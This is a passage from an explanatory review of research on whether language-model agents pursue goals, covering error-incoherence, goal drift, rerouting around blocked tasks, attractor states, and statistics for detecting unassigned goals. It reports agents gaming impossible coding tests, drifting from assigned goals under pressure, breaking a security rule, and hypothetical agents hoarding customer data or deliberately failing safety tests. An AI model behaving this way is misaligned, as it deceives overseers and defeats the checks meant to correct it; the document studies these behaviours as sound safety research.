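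In many of these runs, then, the agent made a mistake and didn't recover. However, Gill and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent sometimes completed and sometimes failed, because they needed both successes and failures to train a classifier to tell them apart. This excluded every task on which different routes always led to success, and on those tasks the agent might have been correcting its mistakes. To check for correction directly, a researcher could restart the agent many times from the middle of a failed run and count how often it recovered.

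### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Another way to use repeated runs is to look only at the errors. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. In this paper from January 2026, they usually collected at least 30 responses to each question and divided the error into two parts:

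Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

Bias is the distance between the average response and the correct one. Variance measures how much the responses differ from their average. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0, because all of its error is bias.

The coding tasks show how the measure behaves. Each task came with a set of automatic tests of the agent's code, and the error was the average squared distance from passing them all, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For a single test that the agent passes in a share *p* of runs, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the variance by the error leaves *p*, so the error-incoherence is simply the pass rate:

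| Share of runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

An agent that improves from passing a test half the time to passing it 80% of the time therefore becomes more "incoherent" on that test, because its remaining failures are occasional. The measure is more informative across many tests, where it can distinguish agents with the same average pass rate. An agent that always passes half of the tests and always fails the other half scores 0, while an agent that passes every test half the time scores 0.5.

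The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included coding and multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had higher error-incoherence, although its accuracy was about the same. But instructing a model to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

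As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but variance made up more of their remaining error. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to stay on course, and pointed out that variance normally builds up along a path, as it does for the coin-tosser, unless something corrects it.

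Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Averaging is hard to apply to agents, because an agent that has sent an email can't take it back and average it with another.

### Does inconsistent failure rule out a goal?

Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, their failures are unlikely to correspond to any stable goal. RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that they had confused a technical definition of "incoherent" with the word's ordinary meaning. By the technical definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly incoherent even though it makes hardly any errors, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent.

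Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, agreed about the broken model and replied that the measure describes only how errors divide into two parts, not how many errors there are or how consistent the successful runs are. Another co-author conceded that "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" where the original had "incoherence".

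They also disagreed about what the measure implies for dangerous goals. RobertM argued that the paper assumed away the possibility of an AI system that deceives people to achieve its goals. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want, so its errors would count as bias.

That is true only if the researcher measures the outcome the system is pursuing. Suppose an employer sends the cyclist to the station every morning, but she only wants to ride for exactly half an hour, and she stops in a different place each day. If the researcher measures her distance from the station, much of her error is variance and she looks incoherent, although the length of her ride never changes. Similarly, an agent that wanted to avoid a tedious part of a task might do so in many ways, so its final answers would vary even though its goal didn't.

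Bias doesn't show that a system has a goal, either. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may just have learned something false. RobertM distinguished bias caused by a lack of ability from bias caused by an inclination to behave in a certain way, though Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction unclear. The distinction matters here for the same reason that Langosco and colleagues separated an agent that skilfully ran past the coin from one that got stuck. To tell the two kinds of bias apart, a researcher needs evidence that the system could have done what it was asked.

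*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questioned the result for reasoning length. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, so longer attempts might produce more varied answers because of the questions rather than the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argued that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes. Errors still varied more in longer runs, but both objections make it harder to say why.

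### Training agents to agree

Researchers can also make an agent's runs more alike without giving it a new goal for the task. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) trained small language models by rewarding agreement between runs, but not success. They compared two runs step by step, scoring each pair of actions as 0 if they were equivalent, 1 if they contradicted each other and 0.5 if the relationship was unclear. They then added up the scores, giving later steps less weight, to measure how far the runs diverged. They trained a network to predict this total from the conversation so far and rewarded the agent for keeping the prediction low.

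Training a model with 7 billion parameters made its runs agree much more on one collection of tasks, reducing their divergence from 0.672 to 0.317. Its success rate fell from 29.7% to 25.0%, although the share of each task that it completed stayed about the same. With only eight test tasks and eight runs of each, the drop may be due to chance.

On one task from another collection, training made failure more frequent. Abichandani and colleagues acknowledged that their method can reinforce unsuccessful behaviour, and that an agent would show no divergence if it always gave the same useless reply. They thought their models had avoided this because the models could already do part of the tasks before training. High agreement between runs may therefore reflect training for agreement rather than the pursuit of a goal.

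### What the agents were told to do

In these experiments, the researcher chose the goal, gave the agent an instruction such as "find Alice's email and send her this message", and checked whether the agent had carried it out. Fifty successful runs are good evidence that the agent can follow the instruction under those conditions, but they don't show whether it was steering towards the result or repeating a familiar procedure, because most of the variation was noise that the agent may never have needed to correct. The scores also weren't compared with a baseline like the shuffled one in the studies of pitchers and walkers.

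Researchers could also use the same recordings to compare outcomes other than success, such as how much money each agent spent, which files it left behind and what access it gave itself. An agent that succeeds in half its runs has the lowest possible outcome consistency, but it might still leave itself with access to the customer database every time.

The newest models that Rabanser and colleagues tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Yagubyan used older ones, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Sonnet 4. Gill and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5 mini. Newer and more capable models now exist and may well be more consistent.

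## Language-model agents when the conditions change

An agent that repeats a task under identical conditions may never need to correct anything, so researchers have also changed the conditions to see whether it finds a new route to the same outcome.

A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the agent may have dropped the goal, lacked the skill to find another route, or misunderstood its situation. Researchers have tried several ways to tell these explanations apart.

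### Turning the map round

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI. They gave it maps written as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and the agent, and asked it to reach the goal one step at a time. The maps came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze with only one route between any two squares. They made ten maps for each combination of size and density and ran the agent ten times on each map, for a total of 3,000 runs. The agent could always see the whole map, so it didn't have to explore or remember anything.

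The researchers counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest path to the goal. On the smallest maps, 97.3% of the agent's moves were correct, compared with 78.7% on the largest. All its moves were correct on open floors, but only 66.6% were correct in full mazes.

They then rotated, reflected or transposed each map (transposing turns rows into columns), or swapped the start and the goal. These changes keep the task equally difficult, and none had a statistically significant effect on any measure. The agent therefore wasn't relying on a rule such as "go down and right", as the CoinRun agent may have been. But these changes are mild, because the altered maps pose the same kind of problem as the originals.

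Other maps contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, and the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were mistakes, but 75% of those mistakes took it towards the key. It reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so its success rate alone would barely have revealed these detours.

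Another type of map had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for an agent with no preference between the routes. Arghal and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions did not always override this association.

### Judging the agent by its own map

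An agent can pursue a goal sensibly and still fail because it is wrong about where things are. This is one reason Arghal and colleagues think behaviour alone is not enough to establish whether an agent is goal-directed. Another is that a system with a different goal might behave as people want, or deliberately fail a safety test, because doing so serves that goal.

They therefore trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's internal numbers, recorded just before it began reasoning about its move. On 11-by-11 maps, a small neural network correctly identified the contents of 75.7% of the squares, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The network's top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. It was much worse at locating walls.

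The researchers then checked the moves that were mistakes on the real map against the reconstructed one, where 57.9% of them were correct. They concluded that many of the agent's failures came from an imprecise picture of its surroundings, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion needs a baseline, because on an open floor two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so even an unrelated map would make many mistakes look sensible. In a full maze, only one move is correct from any square. The reconstructed map explained 88.4% of mistakes when there were few walls and 37.4% in full mazes, as we would expect if luck played a large part. The real map also predicted the agent's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed one.

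Another probe was used to predict the agent's next ten moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Longer sequences were easier to predict before the reasoning, when the probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but that is a low bar because a path often continues in the same direction. The model may begin with a rough plan and then concentrate on its next step.

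It is less clear whether the agent uses this information. When the researchers altered the model's internal numbers, its choice of moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. They saw no effect when they altered a single layer at the points where the probes had found the map. The evidence for an internal plan is therefore weaker than for the Sokoban agent, which usually changed its route when researchers edited its plan.

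### Unwilling or unable

Rajcic and Søgaard asked how we can distinguish having a goal from having the possibility of achieving it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed an answer for tasks that can be divided into parts. They measured how well a model performed each part on its own, calculated how well it should therefore do on the whole task, and compared this with how well it did:

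Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the agent did as well as its abilities allow, even if it didn't solve the task perfectly. A score of 0 means it did no better than an agent choosing at random.

All the tasks involved simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Skills tested separately |
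|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, without knowing their heights | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Choose the two towers and build them | The same three skills, plus building |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

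The agent can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. If it measures a 9 cm block and an 8 cm block once each, it will get them in the wrong order about 20% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each reduces this to less than 1%.

Everitt and colleagues first measured a model's errors when its only task was to estimate the heights of blocks. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 6 cm high. The best tower is 17 cm, and a random pair averages 15.3 cm. If the simulated agent averages 16.8 cm and the real one averages 16.2 cm, they beat random choice by 1.5 cm and 0.9 cm respectively, so the real agent's goal-directedness is about 0.9/1.5, or 0.6.

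The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and may have fallen slightly short only on the information-gathering and combined tasks. Most of the others did not make full use of their abilities. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. The models' ranking was similar across the four tasks.

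Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Its towers were not the best possible.

In the plan-and-execute task, the software replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with a Wikipedia extract. The two leading models still scored very highly. In a separate test, a tower of up to 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the agent could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, the models that rebuilt more also tended to score higher on goal-directedness.

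Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the information-gathering task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its measured abilities would have allowed.

This method improves on counting successes, but a low score doesn't always mean that the agent was unwilling. The agent might have misjudged how accurate its measurements needed to be. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledged, it might also have been pursuing something else, such as keeping its answers short because its training had rewarded brevity. An agent that also made little effort when its skills were tested separately would get too high a score, because the researchers would underestimate what it could do.

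The scores are a poor guide to current agents because the tests took place in March and April 2025 and excluded models trained to reason at length. Everitt and colleagues had to leave these out because the models often invented the environment's replies.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

An agent can also face pressure to pursue a different outcome. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) placed agents in a simulated investment fund and gave them a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the fund's companies. The agents then received news articles and emails that pushed them toward another aim, such as making more money, but never directly instructed them to change their goal.

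The researchers measured *goal drift* by comparing each agent with itself in a run without pressure:

Drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share with pressure

If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable companies without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift was 0.2. If the share rose under pressure, the drift counted as zero.

When the instructions only stated the goal, drift across the four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for maximising profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for minimising emissions. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably.

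However, an agent that keeps buying shares in low-emission companies may be copying its own earlier purchases. To test this, Arike and colleagues told agents to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions. To succeed, an agent had to stop pursuing profit after doing so for up to 64 steps.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs of this kind, even when the temporary phase took up more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. The agents were generally worse at selling the shares they already held than at choosing new ones.

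Conversation length did not seem to be the main cause of the drift, since most of it disappeared when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier replies, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

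Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future models, since it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the original test on newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure in GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B.

They then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and asked them to take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reasoned before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. GPT-5.1 was the only model that recovered consistently across the stock-trading tests.

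In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the agent's instructions from maximising profit to minimising emissions after 15 steps, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. The agents had stopped following the goal in their instructions and were continuing an earlier pattern, which could easily be mistaken for determination.

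The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues thought this might be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing investments.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found that how far coding agents drift from a rule depends on the direction of the pressure. They gave the agents 12 requests and a rule to follow throughout, with comments in the code that opposed the rule. When the rule was to save time by skipping a security check, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in every run. When the rule required the check and the comments favored speed,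 it showed little drift.

The difference in how often GPT-5 mini broke the two rules suggests that it gave security more weight than speed. If it had just forgotten its instructions, we would expect it to break both about equally often. But some of the comments looked like notices from security reviewers or lawyers, so an agent might reasonably have taken them as new information about what its employer wanted. The other two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, rarely broke either rule.

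### Closing the usual route

Experiments from 2026 come closer to James's test by blocking a route that works. The results depend heavily on the model. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that language models of the size it studied do not consistently persist when they meet obstacles.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They created each test as follows:

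1. Record GPT-5.5 completing a task.
2. Identify something that its solution relied on but the instructions didn't mention, such as permission to save files in a particular folder.
3. Change this without telling the agent, for example by making the folder read-only. Leave the instructions and the definition of success alone.
4. Keep the change only if the original solution now fails, a revised one works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once without being told what has changed.

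An agent that repeated the original solution would therefore fail every time. These are the success rates for 140 pairs of original and changed tasks, with five runs of each:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Changed ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 77% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 66% |
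| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 37% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 37% |

The top three models found another route about three-quarters of the time, which is strong evidence that they were not just repeating a fixed solution. GPT-5.4-mini did better than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but much worse on the changed ones, so skill at a task does not reliably predict how well an agent adapts. GPT-5.5's score is harder to interpret because the researchers used the model to build the tests. They targeted the changes at its solutions but kept only tasks that it could sometimes solve.

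Many of the failures occurred because the agents did not understand what had changed. When Singh and colleagues described the change in the instructions, the agents recovered an average of 72% of the success they had lost. In about 80% of runs, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was different. GPT-5.5 then revised its approach in 77.5% of runs, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 47.1%. The weaker agents more often repeated the step that had failed.

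The new route may also be too hard for the agent. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 327 shopping-related tasks, for which they had to search for tools among 1,665 software tools. GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of the tasks when every route was open, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest. Longer tasks were harder even with nothing blocked, so part of this drop reflects the difficulty of the remaining route.

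When an agent gave a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues told it to keep exploring, up to five times, but most models improved by less than five percentage points. In the blocked tasks, agents that failed had usually already found a useful tool but chose the wrong one to call.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, compared temporary faults, which an agent can overcome by trying again, with permanent ones. Some faults produced an error message, while others silently returned false information. The researchers also tried a prompt that warned the agent about tool failures:

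| Success rate | No fault | Temporary, with error message | Permanent, with error message | Temporary, silent | Permanent, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% | 27% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76% | 76% | 40% | 28% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 60% | 30% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 69% | 65% | 43% | 43% | 34% |

When warned, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled temporary faults that produced an error message almost as well as it handled tasks without faults. So it must already have been able to recover from these faults, although its 49% success rate without a warning did not show this. Even with a warning, temporary faults that gave no sign of failure reduced its success rate to 28%. Permanent faults remained much harder, but a quarter of the tasks had no alternative route, and the right response to a permanent fault in those tasks was to stop.

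Silent faults are a weaker test of whether an agent is pursuing its goal, because an agent that believes a false answer has no reason to look for another route, just as Alice had no reason to stop pressing the button that destroyed the paintings.

Training can also improve an agent's ability to find another route. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on ordinary computer tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the changed ones. When they replaced half of the training tasks with changed ones, the model did about as well on the original tasks and succeeded at 27.6% of the changed ones. None of the test tasks had appeared in its training, so it had learned something more general than a list of specific workarounds. But many of the repairs, such as making a folder writable again, are routine in computing, and an agent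 that knows them well may be repeating a familiar fix rather than working out a new route to the goal.

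## Whether the test could reveal goals nobody assigned

In most experiments on language-model agents, researchers set a goal and check whether the agent keeps to it. To find an unassigned goal, they have to look at outcomes nobody requested, such as GPT-OSS-20B's detours to the useless key in the grid world.

Suppose a company has an agent that issues refunds, pays invoices and books meetings. Someone notices copies of the customer list in the agent's own folder, although no task called for one. A test of whether the agent is pursuing those copies might go like this:

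1. List outcomes that no task requests but that a researcher can record, such as the files the agent keeps, the money it spends and the people it contacts.
2. Run the agent on many different tasks, with different tools and obstacles, so that no single task can account for a recurring outcome.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is how often each outcome would occur if the agent pursued only its tasks.
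4. Look for outcomes that occur more often than that.
5. Interfere with any such outcome, for example by deleting the copy while the agent is still working, and see whether the agent restores it.

Without the interference at the end, the test shows only that the runs converge. Language models converge on many things, so relying on convergence alone would produce many false alarms.

### Answers that agree

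Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. A similarity of 1 means two lists match, and unrelated texts score close to 0. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family gave the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

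These figures are hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. Random pairs of answers, mostly to different requests, had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe this as a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline, comparing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The stricter baseline doesn't account for all the convergence, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

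Time was also an unusually favourable example. In a new set of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, but answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Nobody knows how varied people's answers would be, and the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. The researchers collected a few answers from people online but excluded them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

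A model that describes time as a river has learned that this is a likely answer, and nothing here suggests that it is trying to make people think of time that way. Rewording the request can weaken this tendency. The most effective rewordings, such as asking the model to avoid whatever most language models would say, reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the researchers could classify.

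### Loops that survive interference

Some convergence also persists despite disturbance. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had several models paraphrase each of 1,000 English sentences, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The wording usually began to alternate between two versions instead of drifting further from the original.

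Their score is 1 minus the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart, measured as a share of the text, so an exact repeat scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. The loops continued when the researchers switched between four prompts or four models. In another experiment, they edited 5% of the text after every round:

| Edit after each round | None | Synonyms | Insertions or deletions | Swapped words |
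|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Flint's definition requires a system to recover from disturbances, but a ball in a bowl does that too. Paraphrasing is reversible, because if one sentence is a good paraphrase of another, the second is also a good paraphrase of the first. So a model that prefers certain wordings will tend to return to the one it just left. Translating a text back and forth produced similar loops.

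The procedure made the loops stronger. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and Wang and colleagues fed the most probable one into the next round. The loops were weaker when they picked a candidate at random. Each sentence also had its own loop, so the runs did not converge on one outcome that the models could have been pursuing across tasks.

### Conversations that drift to the same themes

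The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report that Anthropic published with the model, describes a more puzzling case. Researchers connected two copies of the model, told them they were free to do whatever they wanted, and analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns. In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By the end, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, and some finished in emoji or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, on average 96 times.

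Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said that it had emerged without intentional training. It looks like a good candidate for an unassigned goal because nobody requested it and it recurred across hundreds of conversations. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests in which the model had a specific task or role.

However, when the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, typically before reaching the spiritual themes. If they had been trying to reach that state, we would expect them to keep talking until they did. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, mention a simpler explanation, which is that each copy repeats its partner's positive tendencies in a slightly stronger form. The effect would then build up over many turns, as when a loudspeaker squeals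 because a microphone is picking up its output.

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared many Claude models on the same kind of test, again with 200 conversations each. It found the bliss state in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none by models from the 4.5 generation onwards. But *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did reach it, as did models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Three other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly did not.

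The two teams gave the models different opening instructions and counted different things as bliss. Anthropic looked for long strings of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, sort each conversation into six phases, and they counted the last two as bliss. Whether Sonnet 4.5's conversations converge on bliss therefore depends partly on the definition.

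Conversations between copies of newer Claude models ended differently. In 57% of Claude Opus 4.6's conversations, the copies finished by exchanging single emoji, and 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in a circular discussion of their failure to end the conversation. Some pairs invented a small task at the start but abandoned it within a few turns. Anthropic described this as "a lack of directedness in the absence of an external objective". Pairs that dropped their own tasks so quickly showed little sign of the persistence that a test for goals is meant to detect.

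Ko and Geiping found convergence of a different kind in debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final messages tended to fall in a characteristic region of a map based on meaning and style. This still happened when the copies had neutral roles or when the researchers reran some debates with new random seeds.

One of their measures is less informative than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own messages. They took values above 1 as a sign of separation, but the ratio cannot be less than 1, and it equals 2 if the two models' messages have the same centre and spread. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The maps and the repeated debates are better evidence that each model has its own habits.

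### Telling a habit from a goal

A control condition can rule out only some false alarms. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), models from different families described a self-referential state more similarly than they described any control state. The controls make it unlikely that the models describe everything in similar terms, but they don't rule out that the models had learned the same way of talking about this subject, which would also produce the result.

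In the customer-list example, three explanations make different predictions:

| | The agent copies the list only for tasks that need it | The agent copies the list out of habit | The agent has the goal of keeping a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task needs the list | Makes a copy | Makes a copy | Makes a copy |
| The task doesn't need the list | Makes no copy | Makes a copy | Makes a copy |
| Someone deletes the unneeded copy | Makes no copy | Carries on without it | Makes another |
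| The usual copying tool is missing | Makes no copy | Goes without | Finds another way |

The last two rows apply the test for the controlled variable to an outcome that nobody requested. This won't always give a clear answer. A habit can include the rule "if the file is missing, make it again", so the researcher should vary the interference. And an agent with the goal might take the deletion as a sign that the company objects, and stop.

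The causal test of Kenton and colleagues suggests a further check. The researcher could tell the agent that the company empties its folder after every task. If the agent makes copies to keep them, it should stop or put them somewhere else, but if it copies out of habit, it would probably continue.

Anthropic carried out part of such a test on an outcome that it had listed in advance. Researchers gave Claude models coding tasks that a hidden fault had made impossible. They then counted how often the model gamed the task, for instance by writing code that returned the expected answers without solving the problem:

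| | No extra instruction | Instruction not to game the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 7% |

The instruction removed most of the two newer models' gaming, so they may often have misunderstood what the user wanted. Sonnet 3.7 gamed the tasks just as often when told not to. It may have been pursuing a passing grade, but a strong habit from training would produce the same result. Blocking its usual shortcut and seeing whether it looked for another would help distinguish the two.

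An agent can also be too persistent on an assigned task. OpenAI's 2026 incident disclosures show how hard it is to distinguish this from pursuing a separate goal, because the company had trained one of the models involved to keep working for long periods without giving up (Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, 2026). Cancelling the task partway through might separate the two explanations, since only an agent pursuing a separate goal should then continue.

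### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the agent would leave a copy of the customer list in 5% of runs if it pursued only its tasks. A researcher wants an 80% chance of noticing if the true rate is 15%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not above 5%. The usual approximation, based on the normal distribution, gives the number of runs:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.15 × 0.85)) ÷ 0.10]² ≈ 43

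The number 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection, and 0.10 is the difference between the two rates.

With 1,000 outcomes on the list and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about 50 would raise an alarm even if the agent had no unassigned goals. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of outcomes. Each outcome then has a false-alarm rate of 0.005%, and the chance of any false alarm on the whole list is at most 5%. In the formula, 1.645 becomes 3.891, and the required number of runs rises to about 130, roughly three times as many as for a single outcome.

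Less convenient assumptions raise these figures:

| | One outcome | 1,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Known baseline, normal approximation | 43 runs | About 130 runs |
| Known baseline, exact calculation | About 52 runs | About 170 runs |
| Baseline estimated from an equal number of comparison runs | About 110 of each | About 400 of each |

Repeating the same few tasks also provides less information than running the same number of independent tests. Suppose the researcher runs each of 13 tasks ten times, and results from the same task have a correlation of 0.2. The 130 runs then provide only as much information as about 46 independent ones.

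Choosing the baseline is harder than calculating the number of runs. The researcher could compare the agent with other models, but if those models all learned to copy customer lists too, the comparison would show nothing unusual. A simple program that does the same tasks could also serve as the baseline, but it would lack harmless habits such as making backups, so the agent's backups might look like evidence of a goal. Comparing the agent with itself on tasks where a copy is useless avoids both problems, but the researcher has to know when a copy is useless.

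### Outcomes that nobody listed

The correction for 1,000 outcomes protects against false alarms from outcomes on the list, but the test can't detect a goal whose outcome isn't on it. If the researcher records only files, spending and contacts, they will miss an agent that steers every conversation towards the same political opinion.

One remedy is to record as much as possible and look for patterns afterwards. The bliss state shows that this can work. Anthropic called it unexpected, yet simple counts of words and emoji reveal how common its themes were. But it was easy to see because it filled the transcripts. This method would miss a recurring effect on something outside the record, such as what customers do a week later.

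Choosing a pattern after looking at the data also has the same problem as naming the coin-tosser's goal after the walk, so the researcher needs fresh runs to test it. If the first set of runs suggests ten suspicious outcomes, checking them takes about 74 new runs by the same formula, fewer than checking 1,000 outcomes would take.

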